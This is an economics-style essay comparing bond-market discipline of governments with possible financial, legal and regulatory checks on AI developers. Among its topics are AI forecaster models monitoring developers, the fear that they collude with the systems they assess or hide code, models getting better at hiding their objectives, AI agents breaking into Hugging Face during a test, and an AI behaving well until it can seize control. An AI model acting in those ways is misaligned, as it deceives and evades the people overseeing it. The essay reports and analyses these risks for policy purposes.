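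Market signals influenced budgets much more than fiscal rules did. Governments tightened their budgets markedly after bond yields rose, but responded little to higher interest payments, probably because those payments grow slowly when most debt is long-term. Once the model included bond yields, fiscal rules made only a small difference, which suggests that pressure from lenders can substitute for a rule. In the EU, rules and market pressure reinforced each other.

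Governments that save more when borrowing becomes expensive may save less when it becomes cheap. *The Impact of Sovereign Bond Yields on Fiscal Discipline* (Tkačevs and Vilerts, 2016), a working paper from Latvia's central bank, studied advanced economies between 1980 and 2014 and found that governments' primary balances worsened when long-term yields fell, mainly because spending rose. The effect was particularly strong in the euro area.

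Bond yields can fall for reasons unrelated to a government's conduct, which is a problem for market discipline. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates and help their economies recover. Tkačevs and Vilerts warn that such policies may weaken fiscal discipline as a side effect. By contrast, the Bank of England's purchases in 2022 lasted only 13 trading days, and the government still had to change its budget.

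A government that waits until lenders force it to act may also do more damage when it does. *The Cost of Credibility* (Andrian, Rodriguez and Valencia, 2026) examines budget cuts and tax rises in about 100 countries from 1990 to 2022. When spreads were already high, these measures raised the risk of recession by 7.9 percentage points in countries with stringent fiscal rules and by 2.0 points in those with more flexible ones. A strict rule may reassure lenders in advance, but it leaves the government less room to choose when and how to adjust. The combination that Agnello and colleagues found effective can therefore do harm in a crisis.

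### Why the pressure often comes late

The euro area before 2008 is the clearest case of lenders failing to give a warning. Iara and Wolff report that most members paid less than 0.3 percentage points more than Germany to borrow. If lenders expected to lose 60 percent in a default, a gap of 0.3 points implies that they put the chance of default at about 0.5 percent a year at most. By 2009 Greece and Ireland were paying an average of 1.9 points more than Germany.

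Lenders may have expected other governments to step in, which would breach Lane's third condition. Greece did receive emergency loans, though its private creditors still took a loss. The figures lenders had for Greece were also false. But overspending was not the main cause of trouble everywhere. Rommerskirchen argues that public finances deteriorated mostly because governments rescued banks and lost tax revenue in the recession. Lenders watching only deficits would have missed the danger from the banks.

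Bond markets also seem not to have reacted to open attacks on fiscal rules. Between 2001 and 2005, several political events undermined the Stability and Growth Pact, the agreement through which the EU enforces its deficit and debt limits. In *Market discipline under a politicised multilateral fiscal rule*, Bauer and Zenker (2011) found that the credit risk of various euro area members did not rise in response, and concluded that investors had never considered the pact credible. If so, lenders were paying attention but had no confidence in the pact to lose. Either way, governments could weaken the rule without paying more to borrow.

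The IMF says markets sometimes keep financing unsustainable policies, then reverse sharply when investors recognise the problem. The reversal can overshoot because higher interest rates make default more likely.

Suppose a government owes 120 percent of GDP, and both its interest rate and its growth rate are 3 percent. It can keep its debt ratio stable without a primary surplus. If frightened lenders demand 6 percent, the government will need a primary surplus of about 3.5 percent of GDP every year to keep the ratio stable once it has refinanced its debt. If it can't manage that, it may default, which would seem to prove the lenders right even though it could have kept paying at the old rate.

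Countries in the euro area are especially exposed to this because they can't print the currency they owe. Rommerskirchen warns that pressure from lenders can then worsen the problem it is meant to fix. A government may respond as the theory requires and still see its interest bill rise faster than it can cut spending.

Any comparison with AI should be based on how bond markets have actually behaved. Lenders forced Britain to abandon a budget in under four weeks, but for most of a decade they charged euro area governments almost the same rates regardless of the risks those governments were running. Late pressure can still help with public debt, because a government can repay it afterwards, but it would do little about a permanent loss of control over AI.

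## Whether anything disciplines AI developers as bond markets do governments

A government's lenders earn interest for bearing the risk of default, and they can sell their bonds or decline to lend again when the bonds fall due. People exposed to catastrophic AI risk aren't paid for bearing it and have no loan to withdraw.

AI developers don't compensate the public for the risk they impose, and full compensation would far exceed their revenue. Suppose a company ran a 1 percent risk every month of killing everyone, in line with the AI Futures Project's example cap. At the official value of life that Jones uses, $100,000 per person for a 1 percent risk, compensating 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion a month. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, roughly one six-thousandth of that cost. Values based on small individual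 risks may not extend to everyone dying at once, but a better estimate is unlikely to close a gap this large.

Other people have money at stake in AI companies, and the law could give more people a claim. For them to discipline developers as lenders can discipline governments, a version of Lane's conditions would have to hold. They would need a claim that loses value as the danger grows, they would need to know how large the danger is, and they could not expect someone else to cover their losses. The developer would also have to change its conduct in response.

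### What shareholders and lenders stand to lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. By 3 December the company was worth about $1.6 trillion, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. A 1 percent chance of losing the whole company costs them an expected $16 billion, about one two-thousandth of what the same risk costs Americans as a whole.

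Shareholders and executives would die in an extinction too, and fear of death may restrain some of them, but they can also profit from taking the risk if it raises the share price. An executive who owns 1 percent of the company, a stake of $16 billion, would gain $1.6 billion if a risky release raised the share price by a tenth. A 1 percent risk of death would cost the same person $100,000 at the official value of life, or $10 million if they valued their own life a hundred times as highly.

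Lenders have more reason for caution than shareholders, because they earn fixed interest and get no share of a boom. Even so, the risk of extinction drops out of the spread they charge. Let c be the chance that AI kills everyone within the year, and d the chance that the company defaults if that doesn't happen. For a lender who loses everything in either case, a safe bond and the company's bond are equally attractive when

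(1 - c) × (1 + safe rate) = (1 - c) × (1 - d) × (1 + risky rate)

The factor (1 - c) cancels, so the spread depends only on d. The blogger thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the stock and the bond "perform identically" if AI kills everyone.

The spreads on Anthropic's debt therefore reflect ordinary default. In June the rating agency KBRA gave the company BB+, one step below investment grade, for a $35 billion deal to finance chips, as 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic信用评级曝光*. Junior debt that relied on Anthropic's own credit paid about 8.5 percent, while senior debt guaranteed by the chipmaker Broadcom paid 5.75 percent. If lenders expect to lose 60 percent in a default, the difference implies that they see about a 4 percent chance of default each year.

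KBRA saw figures for revenue and operating income and a forecast for one quarter, but not free cash flow. If a rating agency learns so little about a company's finances, lenders are unlikely to know much about its catastrophic risk.

Guarantees also weaken lenders' motive to investigate AI developers. Nvidia and Broadcom have guaranteed billions of dollars in loans to firms that buy their hardware and rent it to AI developers, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. A lender with such a guarantee needs to study the chipmaker more than the developer.

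#### Debt can push a developer to go faster

By late November some of Anthropic's junior debt yielded more than 10 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). The fund managers it quotes were worried about roughly $900 billion of spending commitments, of which nearly $70 billion falls due within a year. An investor in The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) also cites the company's short history and the circular dealings between AI firms and their suppliers, but neither this investor nor the fund managers mention a catastrophe.

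Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company has warned that slower growth could increase the risk of defaults, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer that pauses for safety may therefore look like a worse borrower and have to pay more interest, whereas lenders charge a government more when it overspends.

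Lenders' influence also varies with a company's need for cash. Anthropic has a $15 billion credit line whose interest rate depends on its credit rating. Moving from the lowest investment grade to an A rating would cut the rate by half a percentage point, saving $75 million a year if the company borrowed the full amount. That is a small sum for a company with $16.8 billion of revenue in a single quarter. But Anthropic will need far more money to meet its commitments, so lenders who wanted safety conditions could probably get some.

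Shareholders have less power. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. This protects them equally from investors who want more speed or more caution.

### How markets reacted to the incidents and pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In September, the heads of several leading developers called for slower progress, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. If investors price catastrophic risk at all, some sign of it should have appeared during these months.

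OpenAI's rising valuation is weak evidence that investors don't discipline AI developers, because revenue growth could hide a discount for danger. Reuters reported in September that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up 64 percent from $852 billion in March. If investors had doubled their estimate of OpenAI's future profits over those six months, its valuation should have doubled too. The $1.4 trillion would then be 18 percent too low, and the shortfall would reflect something else, possibly danger.

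Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and 许's figures put $11.5 billion of that in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about 2.4 times first-quarter revenue. With growth this fast, even a large penalty for danger would be hard to see.

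Price changes around particular events are more informative, because less else changes in a day.

| Date in 2026 | News | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | First trading day after AI leaders call for a slowdown | Chip index falls 5.9 percent, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gain at least 2 percent |
| 6 October | The week after OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Nvidia closes at a record |
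| 8 October | A report puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, not $70 billion | Nvidia falls 2.9 percent and Micron 4.8 percent |
| 25 November | Worry about debt, new tariffs and inflation | Anthropic falls as low as $73.85, below its $83 offer price |
| 3 December | Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq 100 index | Shares reach $125.25 overnight, then slip after a report that OpenAI will miss its revenue target |

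The September figures come from Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, and the October figures from Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*. If investors had feared a catastrophe on 14 September, they would have had no reason to buy Microsoft shares. They seem to have expected somewhat slower spending on data centres, which hurts companies that sell chips and helps those that buy them. One analyst called any fall in AI stocks a buying opportunity, arguing that competition with China would prevent a major slowdown.

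The November sell-off was much larger. The price of insurance against default reached a record for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18 percent, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI and has borrowed heavily to expand. CNA attributes the sell-off mainly to debt and rising costs, and partly to Democratic gains in the midterm elections, which investors expected to bring more regulation.

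Regulation could lead markets to discipline developers indirectly. If alarming incidents lead voters to demand rules that reduce profits, shareholders have a reason to want fewer incidents, but also to want fewer people to hear about them. The 14 September reaction also followed a warning from the developers themselves, so a chief executive could conclude from it that candour costs suppliers money.

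OpenAI's delay of its latest model looks more like a management decision than a concession to investors. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share listing in 2026 as unwise and said that a private company can make decisions that don't serve its shareholders, according to ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* (2026). Altman evidently expected public shareholders to make caution harder. Industry insiders interviewed for Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) also doubted that the race for AI supremacy was compatible with safety.

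#### What investors were told

Anthropic has warned investors about its risks at length. The risk section of its prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure whether they are aligned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

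Investors still put in $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Demand was strong enough for the company to raise both the price and the size of the offering beforehand (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). This doesn't prove that investors thought the warning false, because someone who took Amodei's estimate entirely seriously could still buy the shares. Keeping the money in the bank would offer no protection from extinction.

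### When damages exceed what a developer can pay

Courts can give the public a financial claim against AI developers that markets don't. A developer that has to compensate everyone it harms has a financial reason to avoid harm, and that reason grows with the damage. It stops growing once the damages exceed what the developer can pay, at which point lawyers call the company judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model early. Early release has a 99 percent chance of adding $50 billion to the developer's value and a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage.

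- If the owners had to pay for all the damage: 0.99 × $50 billion - 0.01 × $20 trillion = -$150.5 billion
- If they can lose only the company: 0.99 × $50 billion - 0.01 × $1 trillion = +$39.5 billion

The release is a terrible gamble for society but a good one for the owners. Raising the damages to $100 trillion would not affect the owners.

No court can collect damages after a catastrophe, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge for the risk earlier. When an AI system does smaller harm that could have been far worse, courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost.

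In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a company's network and does $10 million of damage. The court finds that releasing such an agent carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe. It awards the victim $10 million in compensation and adds $2 billion for the expected cost of that risk. A large developer can pay this amount. If there are 10,000 such cases for every catastrophe, the developers involved together pay the full $20 trillion in advance.

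This is the most promising of the legal ideas, because the developer pays while it still has the money and the public is still alive to benefit. But the award depends on a probability that nobody knows. The extra award should be $200 billion if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, but $20 million if it is 1 in a million, and expert witnesses could defend either figure. American courts would also face a constitutional obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the ratio in the example is 200 to 1.

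Weil's approach also depends on smaller harms occurring before a catastrophe. It would work fairly well for cyberattacks, where a developer with poor safeguards will probably cause many minor incidents before a major one. But if an AI system behaved well until it could take control, there would be no earlier victims to sue the developer.

A court can also act before any damage occurs. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. An injunction works even against a developer that could never pay for the harm, but a judge who grants one acts as a regulator, without help from market prices.

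### Insurers and the nuclear precedent

An insurer is closer than a shareholder to the lender that AI developers lack, because it loses money when the developer harms other people. It can raise the premium when it sees more danger, much as a lender raises the spread. If an insurer covers a $1 billion loss and raises its estimate of the yearly probability from 1 to 4 percent, the fair annual premium rises from $10 million to $40 million.

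A rich developer would hardly notice an extra $30 million. The insurer can apply more pressure by refusing cover, as a lender can refuse to roll over a bond. But while a government that can't borrow has to cut its deficit, a developer without insurance can carry on as before unless the law requires it to be insured.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. They may make such companies more careful about which models they buy, but may also leave victims to bear more of the losses when something goes wrong.

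In October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also doubted that insurers had the expertise, since they have no history of such claims.

Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damage.

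The shared layer also gives each nuclear operator a reason to care how its competitors run their reactors, because it may have to pay for their accidents. If three AI developers each promised up to $50 billion towards the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, each would have money at stake in the others' safety and enough technical knowledge to judge it. But they might use safety as a pretext to hold back a rival, so a regulator would have to check their complaints.

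The $150 billion pool in this example would cover a very destructive cyberattack, but less than 1 percent of a $20 trillion catastrophe. The cap is also a bailout written into law, because developers know in advance that somebody else will bear the rest. Congress accepted this for reactors because it wanted private companies to build them, but it would be harder to justify for a technology whose worst outcome is extinction.

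Insurance shifts the cost of harm from the developer to the insurer, which doesn't in itself reduce the harm. Ziosi and colleagues therefore leave risk transfer out of their definition of mitigation. An insurer makes the public safer only if it inspects the developer, charges more for bad practice and refuses to insure the worst cases. If it charges every developer the same premium, a careless one has less reason to improve than it would without insurance.

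### Bonds that lose money in a catastrophe

Catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes, could give AI developers something like a lender. Investors put money into a trust and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens before the bond matures. Because the money is already in the trust, it is available even if the issuer goes bankrupt.

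In a hypothetical AI version, a regulator would require each developer to issue $1 billion of these bonds, and the trust would pay victims if the developer's models caused more than $10 billion of damage within three years. If investors asked for 4 percentage points above the safe rate, that would suggest they put the yearly chance of a payout at about 4 percent or somewhat less. After a serious incident they might ask for 8 points on new bonds, which would raise the developer's yearly cost by $40 million. If no one would buy the bonds at any price, the developer could not meet the requirement and would have to stop.

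This arrangement meets more of Lane's conditions than ordinary debt does. Investors lose money when others are harmed, they have no guarantee, and anyone can follow the price. They would still know less than the developer about its models, and they would be pricing an event with no track record. A regulator could help by publishing incident reports and giving investors safety test results.

The catastrophe bond market is also too small to absorb cover for losses in the trillions soon. Investors held somewhat more than $50 billion of catastrophe bonds of all kinds in 2025. And as with corporate debt, their prices can't reflect the risk of extinction, because investors who expect to be dead have no reason to care whether the trust keeps the money.

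### What interest rates can reveal

Extinction risk cancels out of the difference between two bonds' yields, but it might still raise interest rates in general. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish) argues that rates should rise if people expect advanced AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die, so lenders offer less money at any given rate and borrowers want more.

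A standard formula shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly hazard of extinction + θ × growth rate

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly people's desire for extra income falls as they grow richer. If θ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent a year adds 8 percentage points to the real rate, and so does a yearly hazard of 8 percent.

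Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk would create a combined yearly hazard of 0.36, adding about 36 percentage points to interest rates. Broadcom-guaranteed debt paid 5.75 percent in June 2026, before adjusting for inflation, so lenders weren't charging for a risk that large. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is harder to rule out. Spread evenly over ten years, it would add between 1.1 and 2.9 points, which could be hard to distinguish from other influences on interest rates. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent over a century would add only 0.1 points.

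Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real rates that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. One reply is that investors who disagree have no good way to correct the price. Someone who foresees a catastrophe can bet that bond prices will fall, but profits only if other investors come to share the fear before the catastrophe. Ordinary savers could act on the belief by spending more now, but many can't borrow against future income, and a pension fund can't spend its members' savings early just because its manager is pessimistic.

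The formula's more serious drawback for a regulator is that rates would rise if people expected a boom as well as if they expected a catastrophe, and heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise them even if nobody expected either. A regulator also couldn't tell from rates which developer was responsible. Since every borrower pays them, a careful company would suffer as much as a reckless one, and neither could lower them much by behaving better.

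Low interest rates are therefore some evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor imminent extinction. They are much weaker evidence that investors are right, and they put no pressure on any particular developer.

### Forecasts that trigger a pause

If prices can't convey the probability of a disaster, a regulator could seek estimates directly. The economist Abaluck (2026) proposes in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that a public agency or its contractor run a group of AI models as forecasters. The models would have read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on with its plans.

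A forecast has to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Forecasters estimate the chance that access to the model contributes substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

When the probability crosses a threshold, the developer has to pause. People then audit it, and work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period. This rule for ending a pause is an advantage over proposals that cover only when to stop.

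#### Whether the forecasters are good enough

Abaluck compares AI and human forecasters using ForecastBench, a public set of questions about future events. The best models now perform about as well as the median member of the public who took part, but worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Abaluck would therefore add less frequent estimates from superforecasters until the models match them. Access to a developer's private information might give the models an advantage, but nobody has tested this.

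The forecasters could give valuable evidence of their skill by predicting frequent events, such as release dates, scores of unreleased models and minor security failures. But a good record on these would not show that they can distinguish a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from a 1 percent chance, because a forecaster can be excellent on common events and still be wrong about rare ones.

The forecasting models would run without any outside connection, so that one developer's model couldn't leak another's secrets. They would output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Abaluck worries that they might collude with the systems they assess, and would therefore use several models of different origins without telling developers which. Developers that deliberately hid information could lose their permission to train models, and their staff could face prosecution. Abaluck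 admits that nobody can entirely prevent a frontier model from hiding code on its own.

#### Choosing the threshold

Abaluck leaves the threshold open, but says that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would clearly demand immediate action. Even that is stricter than the AI Futures Project's example, because a single company running a 1 percent risk every month would stay within the project's cap but reach a risk of 11.4 percent over a year.

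Abaluck suggests that the headline risk figure might be the largest of the separate risks. If a developer carries a 4 percent chance each of a biological disaster, a cyber disaster and loss of control, the largest is 4 percent, but the chance of at least one is about 11.5 percent if they are independent. The combined figure is better for a risk budget because a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by spreading its risk across categories.

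Forecasts would give a regulator the information that bond markets are supposed to provide, and probably sooner. But the forecasters have no money at stake, and a developer does not have to respond to a forecast unless the law requires it. Lenders withdraw to protect their own money, while a regulator who orders a pause may face a hostile government, a rival country and shareholders with a trillion dollars to lose.

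### How much a developer could pay

The pressure from insurance and liability weakens as the harm grows, because developers can pay for a smaller share of it. Victims of a disaster caused by Anthropic could collect at most its market value of $1.6 trillion, and in practice less, because its shares would fall sharply afterward.

| Damage | Largest share Anthropic could pay | What could put a price on the risk |
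|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All of it | Ordinary insurance and lawsuits |
| $100 billion | All of it, though slightly more than its $96 billion in cash | Pooled insurance, catastrophe bonds |
| $20 trillion | 8 percent | Punitive damages for smaller incidents beforehand |
| Extinction | Nothing | Nothing that pays out afterwards |

Losses of around $1 billion also have a good chance of recurring. After a few dozen such losses, insurers would know roughly how often each kind happens and which developers cause more than their share, and they could set premiums accordingly. A regulator could then leave much of the enforcement to insurers, provided cover was compulsory and developers couldn't hide incidents.

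Developers would need to pay in advance for losses in the trillions, based on disputed probabilities. A charge set too low would still do some good, and a developer could recover from one set too high. Charging for the risk could therefore be worthwhile even before experts agree on its size.

A regulator could tax developers on the forecast probability of permanent loss of control while they are taking that risk. But at Jones's value of a life, even a 0.01 percent risk of killing everyone would cost $1,000 per American, or $340 billion in total. That is about five times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so a tax at the full rate would amount to a ban.

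## Escape clauses when the emergency allowance is risk instead of debt

Because markets put little pressure on AI developers to limit extinction risk, a risk budget would have to rely on law or the developers' own promises. Either kind of limit may be hard to keep in an emergency, so many fiscal rules include an escape clause, which suspends or loosens the limit in a defined emergency. AI developers have begun adding similar clauses to their safety policies, mainly in case a competitor acts recklessly.

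### Why governments allow themselves exceptions

Suppose a country has a GDP of 100, collects 40 in revenue and spends 42, so its deficit is 2 percent of GDP. A recession then shrinks GDP to 94. Revenue falls proportionally, to 37.6, while spending stays at 42. The deficit is now 4.4, or 4.7 percent of GDP, without any change in policy. To meet a 3 percent limit, the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by about 1.6 during the recession, which would shrink the economy further.

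Borrowing relieves this kind of emergency directly. The government can keep paying benefits and hospital staff, then reduce the debt once the economy recovers. Borrowing also helps other countries, because households that keep their incomes continue to buy imports. A fiscal escape clause can therefore do more good when many governments use it at once.

IMF work on fiscal rules recommends that the law define which events trigger an escape clause and that an independent body decide whether they have happened. It also recommends a time limit on the exception and a path back to the normal rule.

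The EU's general escape clause met these criteria only partly. It applies in a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the whole EU, and in March 2020 the European Commission and the member states' finance ministers agreed that the pandemic qualified. The EU's combined deficit rose from about 0.5 percent of GDP in 2019 to 6.7 percent in 2020. Output returned to its pre-pandemic level by late 2021, much faster than after the 2008 crisis.

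The Commission had said that when it ended the suspension would depend mainly on whether output had recovered. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, energy prices rose, and the Commission kept the clause in force until the end of 2023. The combined deficit was still about 3.5 percent of GDP that year. In July 2024 the EU opened excessive deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. By then it had also replaced many of the suspended rules, so governments never had to return to them in full.

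The trigger was clear enough, but the ministers who approved the suspension belonged to the governments that wanted to spend. The clause had no fixed end date, and a second emergency extended it after the first had eased. As a result, governments took on more debt, which they can still pay down.

A newer EU clause resembles the AI case more closely because the emergency is another power's conduct. Since 2025, individual countries have been able to exceed their spending limits to pay for defence, as Bulgaria did. The clause allows up to 1.5 percent of GDP a year in extra spending for four years.

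### What the extra risk would have to achieve

Borrowed money pays for hospitals and benefits, but taking a larger risk of catastrophe does not help by itself. It helps only if it lowers some other risk by more. A developer might argue that a more capable model would speed up vaccine research during a pandemic. The more common argument is that a less careful rival will otherwise build the most powerful AI first.

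That argument implies a condition. Assume for simplicity that only the first developer to reach some level of capability can cause the catastrophe. Exceeding the limit then lowers the total risk only if

added risk × chance of being first < fall in the rival's chance of being first × extra danger if the rival is first

The chance of being first is the careful developer's chance after it relaxes its limit. The extra danger is the rival's risk minus the careful developer's risk under the old limit.

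Suppose the careful developer would run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it came first, the rival would run a 30 percent risk, and the rival has a 40 percent chance of coming first. By relaxing its limit, the careful developer raises its own risk to 14 percent and halves the rival's chance of coming first to 20 percent. The looser limit adds 4 points of risk in the 80 percent of cases where the careful developer comes first, which is 3.2 percentage points overall. Coming first instead of the rival in another 20 percent of cases avoids 20 points of risk in each, which is 4 points overall, so the exception is just worthwhile.

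| What happens | Developer's risk if first | Rival's risk if first | Chance the rival is first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps to its limit | 10% | 30% | 40% | 18% |
| It relaxes the limit and gains ground | 14% | 30% | 20% | 17.2% |
| It relaxes the limit and the rival speeds up too | 14% | 34% | 40% | 22% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how fragile the argument is. In the favourable case the total risk falls by less than a percentage point, but if the rival responds in kind it rises by 4 points. The argument also depends on knowing how reckless the rival is, which a developer that wants to go faster has an incentive to overestimate. If the rival's true risk is 20 percent, relaxing the limit raises the total from 14 to 15.2 percent even if the rival doesn't respond.

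The condition fails completely when everyone invokes the clause because the others might. Suppose three developers each raise their risk from 1 to 2 percent a month for six months. The cumulative risk rises from 16.5 to 30.5 percent, and nothing offsets the additional 14 points because no developer has gained on the others. Each could call its own share modest, since the first to raise its risk adds 4.9 points, the second 4.6 and the third 4.4.

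The three developers also have almost no way to return to their budget. Risk already taken cannot be undone, so they could make up for the excess only by taking less risk later. If the budget allowed each of them 1 percent a month for a year, the permitted total was 30.4 percent. They have used slightly more than that in six months, so they would have to run no risk at all for the rest of the year.

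### OpenAI's clause for careless competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. The areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical capability creates a new kind of danger.

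The company must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change publicly. It must remain more protective than the competitor and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a competitor's model could raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This argument is good when the risk comes from people misusing a model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards turn away 100 would-be attackers, and 90 of them switch to a competitor's unprotected model. The safeguards then stop only ten of them, however well they work.

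The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If a competitor has a 6 percent risk of losing control of its model instead of a 2 percent risk, OpenAI's precautions against losing control of its own still reduce the total risk of catastrophe by almost as much, because either model could cause one. But the clause doesn't distinguish between loss of control and misuse. OpenAI's safeguards for High cybersecurity capability protect against both misaligned models and malicious users, and the clause would let OpenAI lower both protections.

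OpenAI's clause has a clearer trigger than many fiscal escape clauses, and its second condition is a rough version of the net-risk test. But an internal advisory group makes the recommendation and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. The clause has no time limit and no procedure for restoring the safeguards. Its upper limit depends on the competitor's safeguards, so if the competitor has almost none, OpenAI can stay within the limit with very few.

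Developers could be strongly tempted to use the escape clause. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new monitoring of its most capable models adds about 20 percent to the computing power they need (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A competitor that skipped such monitoring could do about 20 percent more work with the same hardware.

OpenAI said in its announcement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics objected to this clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025), and it is one of the marginal-risk clauses that Stelling and colleagues found. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

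The clause may not survive in this form. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, contains no exception for competitors' behaviour. OpenAI still judges what level of risk is acceptable, but if a model's remaining risk is above that level, the company does not deploy it until further safeguards bring the risk down.

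### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it changed the commitment itself. Its earlier policy required the company to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, even if that meant pausing. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it has made commitments aimed at following them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

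This is like a government promising to keep its deficit below 3 percent only while its neighbours do. The normal rule now depends on what other developers do, so Anthropic no longer needs to declare an emergency before departing from it.

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the industry varies with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendations anyway for known chemical and biological weapons, and for misaligned systems used in high-stakes settings. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, but recommends a higher standard for the industry, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal a model or reliably break its safeguards.

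The old commitment may also have been less absolute than Anthropic's account suggests. Stelling and colleagues had already found a marginal-risk clause in the company's policy in 2025.

Anthropic's main reason is a version of the net-risk argument. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

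That might justify an exception that applies when the situation arises and requires Anthropic to show that pausing would make the world less safe. Anthropic instead gave up the unilateral commitment in advance, which is a little like repealing a deficit limit because a recession may come one day. Defenders of the decision could answer that a safety policy written during a crisis would be worse, and that a company should not make promises it expects to break.

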